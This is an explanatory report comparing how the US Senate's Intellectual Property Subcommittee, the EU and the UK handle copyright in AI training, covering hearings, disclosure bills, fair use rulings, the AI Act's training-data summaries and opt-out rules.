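# AI and copyright in the US Senate's Intellectual Property Subcommittee, compared with the EU and the UK

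## What is the subcommittee's agenda, and what law do the US, EU and UK start from?

The US Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Intellectual Property deals with patents, trademarks and copyright. Since 2023 it has held hearings on generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, music or video after learning from very large amounts of existing material. Copyright protects much of this material, and developers have often copied it without asking or paying. Subcommittee members have responded with bills, none of which is law. Some would make developers disclose what they trained on, and another would give people control over digital replicas, which are realistic computer-generated imitations of a person's voice or appearance.

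The European Union and the United Kingdom face the same dispute but start from different law. The EU has rules in force on copying and disclosure. In December 2024, the UK government proposed letting developers train on copyright works unless the owners objected, but in March 2026 it dropped that as its preferred option.

### What the subcommittee can do, and who sits on it

The IP Subcommittee can call witnesses and question agencies such as the Copyright Office, which registers works and advises Congress. It cannot make law, and a bill can pass without its approval. A senator introduces a bill, usually with cosponsors. Copyright bills go to the full Judiciary Committee, whose chair largely decides which ones it considers. Committee members then amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the Senate floor. The majority leader controls the floor schedule, and opponents can usually block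 a vote unless 60 of the 100 senators agree to end debate. The House must pass the same text and the president must sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto.

"Agenda" here means the subcommittee's hearings and the bills its leading members sponsor. Its 2023 hearing on copyright came closest to a common programme when Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, spoke of work groups that would look for compromises. He invited all sides to the table and warned anyone who preferred to take shots from outside that "you may find yourself on the table".

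Tillis has chaired the subcommittee in the current Congress, the 119th, which began in January 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's roster, *Grassley, Durbin Announce Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Assignments for the 119th Congress*, lists Adam Schiff of California as ranking member (the senior member from the minority party). The other Republicans are Mike Lee, Marsha Blackburn, Eric Schmitt, Katie Britt and Ashley Moody; the other Democrats are Sheldon Whitehouse, Chris Coons, Mazie Hirono and Peter Welch.

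The main bills come mostly from members of the subcommittee. Welch, Blackburn and Schiff sponsor the TRAIN Act with Josh Hawley, who is not a member. It would give copyright owners access to training records. Schiff also introduced the CLEAR Act, another disclosure bill. Coons, Blackburn and Tillis back the NO FAKES Act on digital replicas with Amy Klobuchar, who sits on the full committee but not on this subcommittee. These are individual senators' bills, and the subcommittee as a body has no binding position.

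### The hearing of 12 July 2023

Coons, a Delaware Democrat, chaired the subcommittee when it first took up AI and copyright. He opened with an AI-generated song in Frank Sinatra's voice, used with permission, then complained that American proposals for regulating AI had mostly left out intellectual property. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024), he said other governments had addressed it: the EU was planning to make AI companies publish the copyrighted materials they trained on, and the UK gave copyright protection to computer-generated works. Neither example was quite as strong as it sounded. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a public summary of the training materials, not the materials themselves. The UK rule covers who owns what a machine produces, which is a separate matter from what the machine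 may be trained on.

Most of the questions were about opt-outs, which let a developer use a work until its owner objects. Ben Brooks of Stability AI said the company had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on about 2 billion images selected from a public dataset of 5 billion. Artists could search the dataset and ask for removal, and requests had covered 160 million images. Coons asked whether Congress should require something similar. Dana Rao of Adobe thought Congress could require a "Do Not Train" tag that stays with a work wherever it goes, and Brooks pointed to the EU, where an opt-out must be machine-readable.

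Other witnesses objected to relying on opt-outs. Karla Ortiz, a concept artist who has worked on Marvel films, wanted developers to start from public-domain works and license everything else, because many artists do not know that their work is in a dataset or how to write the code that keeps it out. Jeffrey Harleston of Universal Music Group said it is hard to opt out "if you don't know what has been opted in". Senator Alex Padilla asked how a model could unlearn a work that it had already trained on. Brooks said Stability would filter the work out and train some later models from scratch, but other releases were adjusted versions of an existing model and might keep what it had learned. Opting out is therefore much less effective once a model has been trained on the work.

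Hirono asked whether a developer could realistically negotiate with so many copyright owners. Harleston said yes, arguing that streaming services already took in millions of songs a week under licence, even though each track carries separate rights in the recording and the composition. Brooks confirmed that Stability had no payment arrangement for its initial training data. Adobe had trained its Firefly image generator on its own licensed stock photographs, with some openly licensed and public-domain work, and Rao said the company had needed extra engineering to reach the quality it wanted. This is decent evidence that licensed training can work, but weaker evidence that it can work for everyone, since Adobe already ran a stock-photo business.

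Tillis asked which foreign policies were worth stealing. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, saw something to recommend in the EU's opt-out for commercial mining, though he could not see Congress copying the EU rule that stops contracts from overriding researchers' rights. Tillis also put the question in writing to the witnesses, and their answers divide along predictable lines:

- For the developers, Brooks (2023), in *Response to questions from Senator Tillis*, grouped the EU with Japan and Singapore as places that had created safe harbours for AI training with effects similar to American fair use. Asked directly whether Stability had sought licences, Brooks fell back on fair use.
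- For the rightsholders, Harleston (2023), in *Questions from Senator Tillis for Jeffrey Harleston*, praised the record-keeping rules in the draft AI Act, told the US to avoid the Japanese and Singaporean exceptions, and noted that the UK had rejected such a policy.
- Sag (2023), in *Answers to Questions*, thought an express exception on the EU model might help businesses and researchers, but had reservations if it displaced fair use. He also dismissed the UK rule that Coons had mentioned as "not particularly useful" for generative AI.

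Both camps could cite Europe because EU law gives developers an exception for copying but lets owners opt out of it. It also imposes disclosure duties. Tillis was wary of adopting any of these rules. In closing, he said that the Europeans "don't always get it right in the first tranche", although he was sure that some American legislation was necessary.

### The hearings of 2025 and 2026

The Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, which Hawley chairs, held the best-known Senate hearing on pirated training data, not the IP Subcommittee. The hearing, "Too Big to Prosecute?", took place on 16 July 2025 and addressed what its title called the industry's "mass ingestion" of copyrighted works. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) recounts that the attorney Maxwell Pritt accused Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic of the largest domestic piracy of intellectual property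 in the nation's history, and that the novelist David Baldacci said it felt as if someone had stolen everything he had ever created. Klobuchar, a member of that subcommittee, later made a narrower argument in a written question to another witness, the law professor Edward Lee. She wrote that news summaries an AI system builds by scraping journalism in real time are not highly transformative and damage the market for reporting (Lee, 2025, *Written Response to Questions from the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Blackburn, Britt and Coons sit on both subcommittees, which may be part of why people confuse the two.

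The IP Subcommittee returned to the subject on 12 May 2026, in a hearing on the Copyright Office where Register of Copyrights Shira Perlmutter was the only witness. President Trump had tried to dismiss her in 2025, but a court injunction kept her in her post. IPWatchdog's *Senators Defend Copyright Office Independence* reports that Tillis warned against a "race to the bottom" in the contest with China, and that Schiff worried about creators whose work trains systems that later substitute for it. Hirono asked whether Congress should let the courts develop the case law before legislating on AI and fair use. Perlmutter agreed, suggesting that a statute written now would probably be too broad or too narrow.

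The advice to wait applied to only one question. In the same hearing, Perlmutter repeated her office's conclusion that federal protection against unauthorised digital replicas is urgently needed. Disclosure bills are also consistent with waiting, at least in principle, because a court can hardly rule on copying that the copyright owner never discovers.

### What changes in January 2027

The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill that has not become law by then lapses. To revive a bill, a sponsor has to introduce it again under a new number. The sponsor can reuse the text, and the old cosponsors may return, but committee votes do not carry over, so the committee has to start again.

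Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 midterms, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, published that month by the law firm WilmerHale, so they will chair the Senate's committees. Tillis did not seek re-election and is leaving the Senate. Schiff is an obvious candidate to succeed him as subcommittee chair, but committees assign those posts anew in each Congress. The full committee matters more to a bill's fate. It will also have a new Democratic chair, but not Dick Durbin, its senior Democrat, who is retiring.

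This looks like good news for the disclosure bills, since Schiff sponsors two of them, but the president might not sign them. In its legislative framework of March 2026, which Giella quotes, the White House says that training on copyrighted material does not break copyright law and asks Congress to do nothing that would affect how judges resolve the question. The White House also supports protection for voice and likeness, and suggests that Congress consider letting owners negotiate payment collectively without antitrust liability. A replica bill would therefore be easier to enact than any bill that tries to settle fair use.

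### United States: fair use, one case at a time

American law has no special exception for AI training. Developers rely on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without permission. Section 107 of the Copyright Act tells courts to weigh four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
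3. the amount and substantiality of the portion used, in relation to the whole work;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

The developers' best argument is "non-expressive use", which Sag set out for Tillis factor by factor. Courts have allowed search engines and plagiarism detectors to copy whole works, because the copying was a technical step and the public never received the original expression. Sag reasoned that training belongs in the same category if a model's outputs do not resemble its inputs. Its purpose is then highly transformative, meaning different in kind from the original's, and copying the whole work is reasonable for that purpose. In many cases the fourth factor favours the developer too, but the whole argument fails if the outputs reproduce the inputs.

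In 2023, Blackburn pressed Sag about AI output that competes with a song without copying it. Sag answered that commercial replacement is not the test. Judges have since been less sure about that.

Two federal trial judges in California ruled on AI training and fair use in June 2025, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses how closely each kept to the facts of his case. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training language models on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but because the authors had brought too little evidence of market harm. He thought that a flood of competing machine-written books could well defeat fair use on a better record. Anthropic settled *Bartz* for $1.5 billion, and a judge approved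 the deal in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026), which calls the settlement a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. That is too generous to the owners, since the claims left after Alsup's ruling concerned the pirated library and not the training.

In the first appellate decision, on 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters, owner of the legal database Westlaw, against Ross Intelligence, a defunct start-up that had trained a rival research tool on Westlaw material. The court found that 2,243 headnotes, the short summaries that Westlaw attaches to judicial opinions, were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair use (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*).

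Commentators disagree about how far the decision reaches. Mills reads it as a rule that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rightsholders' group, expects it to hurt the large AI companies (*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). The judges described the case more narrowly, calling it an "ordinary copyright case" (Law360, *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*) and stressing that it was not about generative AI (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*). The facts were also very unfavorable to Ross, which had used a rival's material to build a direct competitor. The ruling binds only the federal trial courts of the Third Circuit (Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands), not those in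 California, where *Bartz* and *Kadrey* were decided.

In September 2026, the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI and urged the court to reject any argument that training language models on copyrighted texts violates copyright law. Giella, writing in late November, still describes whether such training is legal as unsettled.

### European Union: two exceptions written in advance

The EU legislated before generative AI was a commercial product. Its 2019 Copyright Directive, which member states had to write into national law by June 2021, contains two exceptions for text and data mining (TDM). The directive defines TDM as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Mining nearly always involves copying, so without an exception it would require permission.

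Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, that mine text and data for scientific research. They must have lawful access to the works. Copyright owners cannot opt out, and a contract term that forbids the mining is unenforceable.

Article 4 covers everyone else and every purpose, including commercial ones. The miner again needs lawful access, and may keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. Owners can exclude a work from the exception by expressly reserving the right to mine it. For material on the public internet, the directive gives machine-readable means as the suitable way to do this. Neither article provides for payment, so an owner who wants money for commercial training has to opt out first and then negotiate. Both exceptions are in force, and the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models (those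 that can do many kinds of task) to have a policy for respecting the opt-outs.

### United Kingdom: a narrow exception and an unanswered question

On paper, UK law is stricter than US or EU law. Since 2014, section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 has let a person with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research. Contracts cannot override this right. The UK left the EU without adopting the 2019 directive, so it has no counterpart to Article 4, and a company that copies protected works in the UK to train a commercial model generally needs a licence. Sag told senators in 2023 that Japan, the UK and the EU had all adopted mining exceptions that allow training, but he did not mention how narrow the UK exception is.

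*Getty Images v Stability AI* might have tested this. Getty, a picture agency, sued over the use of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion. By trial it accepted that there was no evidence of any training in the UK, and it abandoned its claims about training and the model's outputs, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains. The High Court therefore never decided whether training on copyright works in the UK is lawful.

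The remaining claim was secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in an article that one knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". Getty argued that the model itself was such an article, because making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. On 4 November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that a downloadable model can be an "article", since, as *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (Wilkins, 2025) notes, an article can be intangible. But she rejected the claim because a model that has never stored a copy of the works is not an infringing copy. Getty won only a narrow trademark point about early versions of the software.

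Getty had not argued that Stable Diffusion stores its photographs. An analysis on the legal site Mondaq contrasts this with the German *GEMA* case, in which a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and treated the memorised text as a copy. A British claimant with similar evidence could still try that argument.

Popple and Acton (2026) report that Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement but refused Stability permission to appeal the trademark findings. The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, a developer could be liable in Britain for a model trained entirely abroad. If it loses, the UK's strict rule on copying will matter mainly to companies that choose to train models there.

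## How could a copyright owner find out that a work was used for training?

Suppose a novelist has registered a novel with the US Copyright Office and suspects that an AI company trained on it. She has few ways to check. If a chatbot reproduces a passage, that is weak evidence, since it could have learned the passage from reviews that quote it. She could sue and demand the training records during the lawsuit, but she would have to pay for the lawsuit before knowing whether she had a case.

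Two US Senate bills, neither of which is law, would help a novelist find out whether a developer had used her novel for training. The TRAIN Act would let her ask the developer and require it to answer. The CLEAR Act would require the developer to report using the novel even if she didn't ask. The EU's AI Act is in force, but it only requires developers to describe their training data in general terms, and the description need not mention her novel.

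### The TRAIN Act: disclosure on request

The TRAIN Act's sponsors introduced it as S. 2455 on 24 July 2025. It resembles a procedure that copyright owners already use to make internet providers identify alleged pirates. Under the U.S. Senate's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025), to give the bill its full name, the novelist would go through these steps:

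1. She files a proposed subpoena (a legal order to hand over evidence) with the clerk of any federal district court. With it she files a sworn declaration that she believes in good faith that the developer trained on at least part of her novel, that she wants the records in order to find out, and that she will use them only to protect her rights.
2. The clerk checks the paperwork and, if it is in order, must sign the subpoena. No judge weighs her evidence, and she does not need to have sued anyone.
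3. She delivers the subpoena to the developer, which must "expeditiously" give her copies of the training material or records that identify it with certainty. The bill sets no number of days.

The bill requires only a "subjective" good faith belief, so she must honestly suspect that the developer trained on her work but does not need to prove that her suspicion is reasonable. If she acts in bad faith, the developer can ask the court to sanction her. She qualifies even if she has transferred the copyright to a publisher in return for royalties, because the bill covers beneficial owners as well as legal ones.

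Under the bill, a novelist could ask only about her own work. She could not show the copies or records to anyone else without authorisation or consent, and the bill does not specify whose. This would make it harder for authors to pool what they learn. It is less clear whether she could tell another novelist merely that her own book was in the training data.

If the developer does not comply, a court would presume that it had copied the novel, and the developer would have to rebut that. The usual remedies for defying a subpoena would also apply. The presumption would not establish infringement, because the developer could still plead fair use, as the developers in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* did successfully for training.

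Where a developer got a book may matter more to the copyright owner than whether the developer trained on it, since Anthropic settled over its pirated library and not over training. But the TRAIN Act requires only copies or records that identify the work, which a developer could supply without revealing where it got the book.

### The CLEAR Act: a notice before release

Schiff introduced the CLEAR Act, S. 3813, on 10 February 2026 with John Curtis, a Utah Republican. In 2024, as a House member, Schiff had introduced the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act. Like the CLEAR Act, it relied on notices to the Copyright Office 30 days before release. It lapsed at the end of that Congress.

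The U.S. Senate's *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act* (2026) would require anyone who trains or releases a generative model to send the Register of Copyrights a notice with a "sufficiently detailed summary of each copyrighted work" in the training dataset. If the dataset is public, the notice would also have to include the dataset's web address. The notice would be due 30 days before the model's release or first commercial use, including use inside a company. The Register would put every notice in a public online database.

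The novelist could therefore search the database and find her novel, perhaps before the model was released, even if she had never suspected that it was used. The bill sets no deadline for the Register to post a notice and does not define what a "summary" of a novel should contain. The Register would set the form and content by regulation. The title, author and registration number would be enough for her to identify her novel.

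A copyright owner would have to wait longer to find out about older models. The Act would take effect 180 days after enactment, the Register would then have 180 days to issue regulations, and developers would have another 30 days to file. The total wait would be up to 390 days if the Register met the deadline.

The CLEAR Act covers only works registered with the Copyright Office and pre-1972 sound recordings whose owners have filed schedules listing them there. Copyright does not depend on registration, so the bill excludes many copyrighted works, including most writing on the web. It would not help a British novelist who had never registered in the US, although she could still use the TRAIN Act.

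### The AI Act: a public summary of the whole

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content as a whole. The CLEAR Act uses almost the same phrase, but not for the training content as a whole. The EU requirement applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including open-source models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) confirms that providers need not identify specific works, because that would go beyond a summary.

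The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Providers must publish the summary by the time a new model goes on the EU market. If they later train it on more data, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary. They may leave gaps where information is missing or too burdensome to retrieve, but must justify them.

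OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, shows how a large developer fills in the template.

| Field | What the provider must enter | What OpenAI entered |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and model | Names, contact details, any model it builds on, EU release date | GPT-6 Astra, not built on an earlier model, 3 September 2026 |
| Size and content | A broad size range and types of content for text, images, audio and video; latest collection date; languages | Over 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), over 1 billion images, over 1 million hours each of audio and video |
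| Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset; general description of the rest | Text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages; no other names |
| Licensed datasets | Yes or no; types of content | "Other", an answer that the template does not offer, with a note about "broad partnerships" |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known; otherwise a general description | Yes, from unnamed third parties |
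| Scraped websites | Crawlers, their purpose and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, top domain names | GPTBot, about March 2013 to May 2026; kinds of site, but no domain names |
| User data | Whether it came from conversations with the model or from other services | No for the model; yes for products such as ChatGPT and Codex |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed others |
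| Other sources | A description, for example of media the provider digitised itself | Material that OpenAI and its vendors created |
| Opt-outs | Whether the provider signed the EU's code of practice; how it respects opt-outs | Signed; GPTBot follows robots.txt, the file in which a website instructs crawlers |
| Illegal content | General description of how the provider removes it | Filters, keyword rules and classifiers |

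A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same type that the provider used. If a provider used 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens. A typical novel has perhaps 130,000 tokens, so the provider could leave a collection of 2 million novels unnamed.

Providers must list the top 10% of the domain names they scraped, ranked by how much content they took from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, pointed out that the template leaves it unclear whether to rank each type of content separately. Ranking everything together by file size could fill the list with video sites, although the template asks for a representative spread. Websites whose content the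 provider got through Common Crawl need not be listed, because Common Crawl counts as a public dataset.

When GPT-6 Astra came out, the novelist could learn from OpenAI's website that it had trained on Common Crawl and on "document-hosting and sharing services". People upload pirated books to such services, so she might well become more suspicious that her novel was used, but she would not know whether it was there. The Commission recommends that providers tell copyright owners, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain. This is voluntary, and it is more useful to a newspaper with its own website than to a novelist whose book is on other people's websites. The summary might be most useful to her in America, where it could help to support a declaration under the TRAIN Act if that bill passed.

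The duty also covers only material used for training, so it excludes text that a system looks up while answering a question, unless the model learns from that text. Most of the AI news summaries that Klobuchar complained about are therefore not covered.

### What developers have published

Several large developers appear not to have complied with the duty for months. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for the summaries and reported the results in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). They found four labelled summaries, all from small or open developers, and an unlabelled Microsoft document that followed much of the template. They found nothing from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

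They scored the five documents against 242 criteria. The summary for Apertus, a family of open Swiss models, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft responded to the template's question about whether public data went into the model by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

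Many more public summaries appeared as enforcement approached. On 7 August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) graded most of the summaries C for transparency and C- to D for usefulness. None of the providers assessed had named the specific websites they crawled. Most of those that used Common Crawl did not say which version, information that would have let copyright owners look for their pages in the archive. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* later counted 80 summaries and 46 models without one.

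A poor grade does not prove a breach, because the lab, where two of the January study's three researchers work, grades optional fields as if they were compulsory. Even with a good grade, an owner may not be able to find a work. Bria, an image generator trained only on licensed data, got an A for usefulness partly because the template requires so little information about licensed data.

The template does require domain names, but OpenAI instead lists categories of website, such as research repositories and government resources. xAI's *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5* (2026) does the same, with a very similar list.

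### Enforcement, and who gets the money

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). It has also launched a complaint tool.

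Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the European Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had published no summary or had not answered the Commission's informal questions. A company that ignores a formal request can expect another one, and then risks a fine.

OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, which lists no domain names, came out nine days after those first requests. The Commission has not announced a fine over any summary. Even vigorous enforcement would leave the novelist's question unanswered, because the AI Office checks whether a provider has filled in the template properly, not whether it used a particular work.

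The maximum EU fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Commission fines ordinarily go into the EU budget.

The CLEAR Act's penalties are much smaller. An owner would have to sue, and the court could then impose at least $5,000 for each failure to file a notice, up to $2.5 million a year for any one developer. If courts counted one failure per model, a developer that left thousands of novels unreported could face a penalty of as little as $5,000. The money would go to the Register to help run the Copyright Office.

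The novelist could recover her legal costs and ask for an injunction to stop the developer from using her novel until it filed. The injunction may be the more serious threat to a large company, particularly if a court read it as keeping a finished model off the market.

The TRAIN Act has no fixed fine. The novelist would not receive the penalty for a failure to disclose under any of the three, so any compensation would have to come from a licence or an infringement claim.

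### The objections

Developers argue that their choice of data is a trade secret. The Commission largely accommodated them in its template, which does not require the exact mix of sources and asks for little more than a ticked box for licensed datasets. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for accepting broad ranges where the group had proposed precise figures for the size and composition of datasets.

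The trade secret objection is strongest against the CLEAR Act, because any competitor could learn from the database which registered books a rival had used. It is much weaker against the TRAIN Act, under which each owner sees only records about her own work and must keep them confidential. The EU's list of domains would show where a developer got its data but not how it filtered or weighted that data, which is probably the more valuable secret.

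Developers also object that identifying works is burdensome. A scraped page has no registration number, and a developer cannot easily compare billions of documents with the Copyright Office's records. Tech Policy Press' *How big AI developers are skirting a mandate for training data transparency* argues that well-funded labs should be able to do what smaller open-source developers have already done. This argument is convincing for the EU template, but the CLEAR Act would require far more than any of those developers has produced.

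Under the TRAIN Act, the copyright owner names the work, so the developer only has to search for it. Artists could already search the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, so very large datasets can be searched. The number of requests could still be a problem because the bill does not limit how many subpoenas a developer might receive.

Owners have the opposite complaint about the EU, that a summary that does not identify works does not tell them whether they have a claim. The Commission replies that the AI Act requires only a summary, and that owners have other remedies, such as court orders for information under the EU's directive on enforcing intellectual property rights. But those orders are generally available only in infringement proceedings, so the novelist would again have to sue to find out whether she has a claim. Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in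 *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that data transparency policies often miss their aims because they take too little account of research on what makes disclosure effective.

### The UK: best practice for now

The UK government heard the same arguments in its consultation, which drew 11,520 responses. Most respondents wanted developers to disclose their sources, according to its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The creative industries favoured mandatory standards, while technology companies preferred high-level, industry-led commitments.

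The UK government agreed in March 2026 that more transparency would help owners assert their rights, but it did not propose a law, although the House of Lords had pressed for one in 2025. It plans to develop best practice with industry and experts, monitor the effects of other countries' rules, and use both to inform any future legislation. Best practice is not binding, so the decision gave British owners no right to find out whether their works were used. They can read the EU summaries, which are public.

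Waiting to see how foreign rules work is reasonable, but the EU's first year is a poor test because the Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026. The replies to the Commission's information requests, and what it does about the missing domain names, should be much better evidence.

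## Must developers ask permission, or must owners object?

A copyright owner who can prove that a developer trained on her work may still have no right to stop the training or charge for it. In the EU she generally needs to have objected, in the UK the copying must have happened there, and in the US a court must reject the developer's fair use defence.

### The EU: what counts as an objection

A small French publisher of walking guides might put sample chapters on its website and forbid copying for AI training in its terms of use, but do nothing else to keep crawlers out. Would those terms count as opting out?

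For material on the public internet, the EU's 2019 directive expects a machine-readable reservation. The publisher could make one in several places:

- The robots.txt file, which instructs crawlers, covers only the publisher's own site, so it does nothing about a bookshop that posts the same chapter.
- Metadata is a label inside a file or web page. It travels with the work until someone saves the work in a form that strips the label out.
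- Website terms are ordinary sentences written for people. The directive's preamble lists them among the machine-readable means, without explaining how a crawler is supposed to act on them.

German courts considered whether an owner can object through website terms when the stock photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a nonprofit that built a public dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. The picture agency that displayed his photograph banned automated programs in its website terms. In September 2024 Hamburg's Regional Court ruled for LAION under the exception for scientific research, but suggested in passing that an objection in plain language might be enough now that AI can process it. The Higher Regional Court also ruled for LAION in December 2025, and found Kneschke had not shown that the software available in 2021, when LAION copied the photograph, could have recognised and obeyed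 the terms.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Fotograf klagt am Bundesgerichtshof gegen KI-Training* (2026). It is due to rule on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

*Like Company v Google*, the first generative AI case before the EU's Court of Justice, concerns a Hungarian publisher's complaint about Google's Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court, concluded that EU law generally permits training under the mining exception. According to the Court's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), he also considers the training questions inadmissible because there is no evidence that Google trained on the publisher's articles. He answered them only for completeness, and he warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some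 of his views on such hypothetical matters are provisional. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports that Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a valid opt-out. He would also accept website terms if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. Developers would also have to avoid obvious pirate sites and respect technical barriers.

The walking-guide publisher's position may depend on when the crawler visited. Its terms would probably have failed the Hamburg appeal court's test in 2021. They have a much better chance in 2026, when a developer whose software summarises contracts for customers would have to argue that the same software cannot read a paragraph of terms. The publisher would still be unwise to rely on the terms alone, since editing robots.txt takes very little effort.

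Opting out of training also does not settle what a chatbot may do with a page it looks up while answering a question. It may repeat the facts in an article, but Szpunar thinks it can infringe a press publisher's rights by bypassing a paywall or by reusing so much of the wording that the reader no longer needs the original.

### The AI Act and models trained abroad

Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must include identifying and respecting opt-outs, using state-of-the-art technology. This duty is in force. The Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary way to show compliance, and companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to:

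- write a copyright policy, keep it up to date and follow it;
- crawl only material they can lawfully access, without getting round paywalls, and avoid websites that European courts or authorities have identified as persistent commercial pirates;
- obey robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable protocols that standards bodies have adopted or owners widely use;
- take proportionate steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works, and prohibit infringing uses in their own terms;
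- give copyright owners a contact point and a way to complain.

Because a paragraph of website terms is not a protocol, a signatory could keep its promise about robots.txt and still overlook the walking-guide publisher's terms, even if a court would later find those terms valid.

Much of the largest training takes place in the US, but according to Recital 106, in the AI Act's preamble, the duty applies to models offered in Europe regardless of where the copying took place. Lawmakers drafted the recital to stop developers from gaining an advantage through looser foreign rules. Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, contrasts this aim with the American position.

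But a recital only helps to interpret a law, and copyright is territorial. IE-Forum's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright* recounts that Szpunar questioned Google at the *Like Company* hearing about whether the law of the country where training took place should apply. The most likely way to reconcile the recital with territoriality is that the Commission can fine a provider for having no proper policy, but an owner cannot sue in Europe over copying that took place entirely in Virginia. In that case, the French publisher could complain to a regulator but could not recover damages.

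### A shared signal, and the question of payment

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced that they would read the same training opt-out in robots.txt. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* also lists Anthropic, whose employee Kevin Kelley wrote the draft. Sasson's *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (2026) explains that the site owner writes a set of rules under a new shared name and can make exceptions. Kelley's example blocks a whole site except its press kit. Existing rules don't count as the new signal, even if they are addressed to every crawler.

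When Sasson wrote on 1 November, none of the three companies honoured the signal. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes it as voluntary, and the company expects to implement it "in the coming months". OpenAI also published a post titled "Fair use benefits everyone" the same day, so it was not conceding that it needs permission.

The signal should save owners from writing separate rules for every company, but it will not get them paid. In a resolution of March 2026, the European Parliament called for owners to be paid and for a presumption that a developer has used a work if the developer fails to meet its disclosure duties. The resolution is not binding, and Article 4 remains unchanged. Only the Commission can propose legislation, and it must review the directive, though no earlier than June 2026.

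National governments may have some power to help press publishers. In an opinion of 19 November 2026 on a Belgian law, Szpunar accepted that a state may supervise negotiations between publishers and online services and make the services hand over the information needed to set a price. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press release No 168/26* (2026), he added that both sides must stay free to end the negotiations without a deal.

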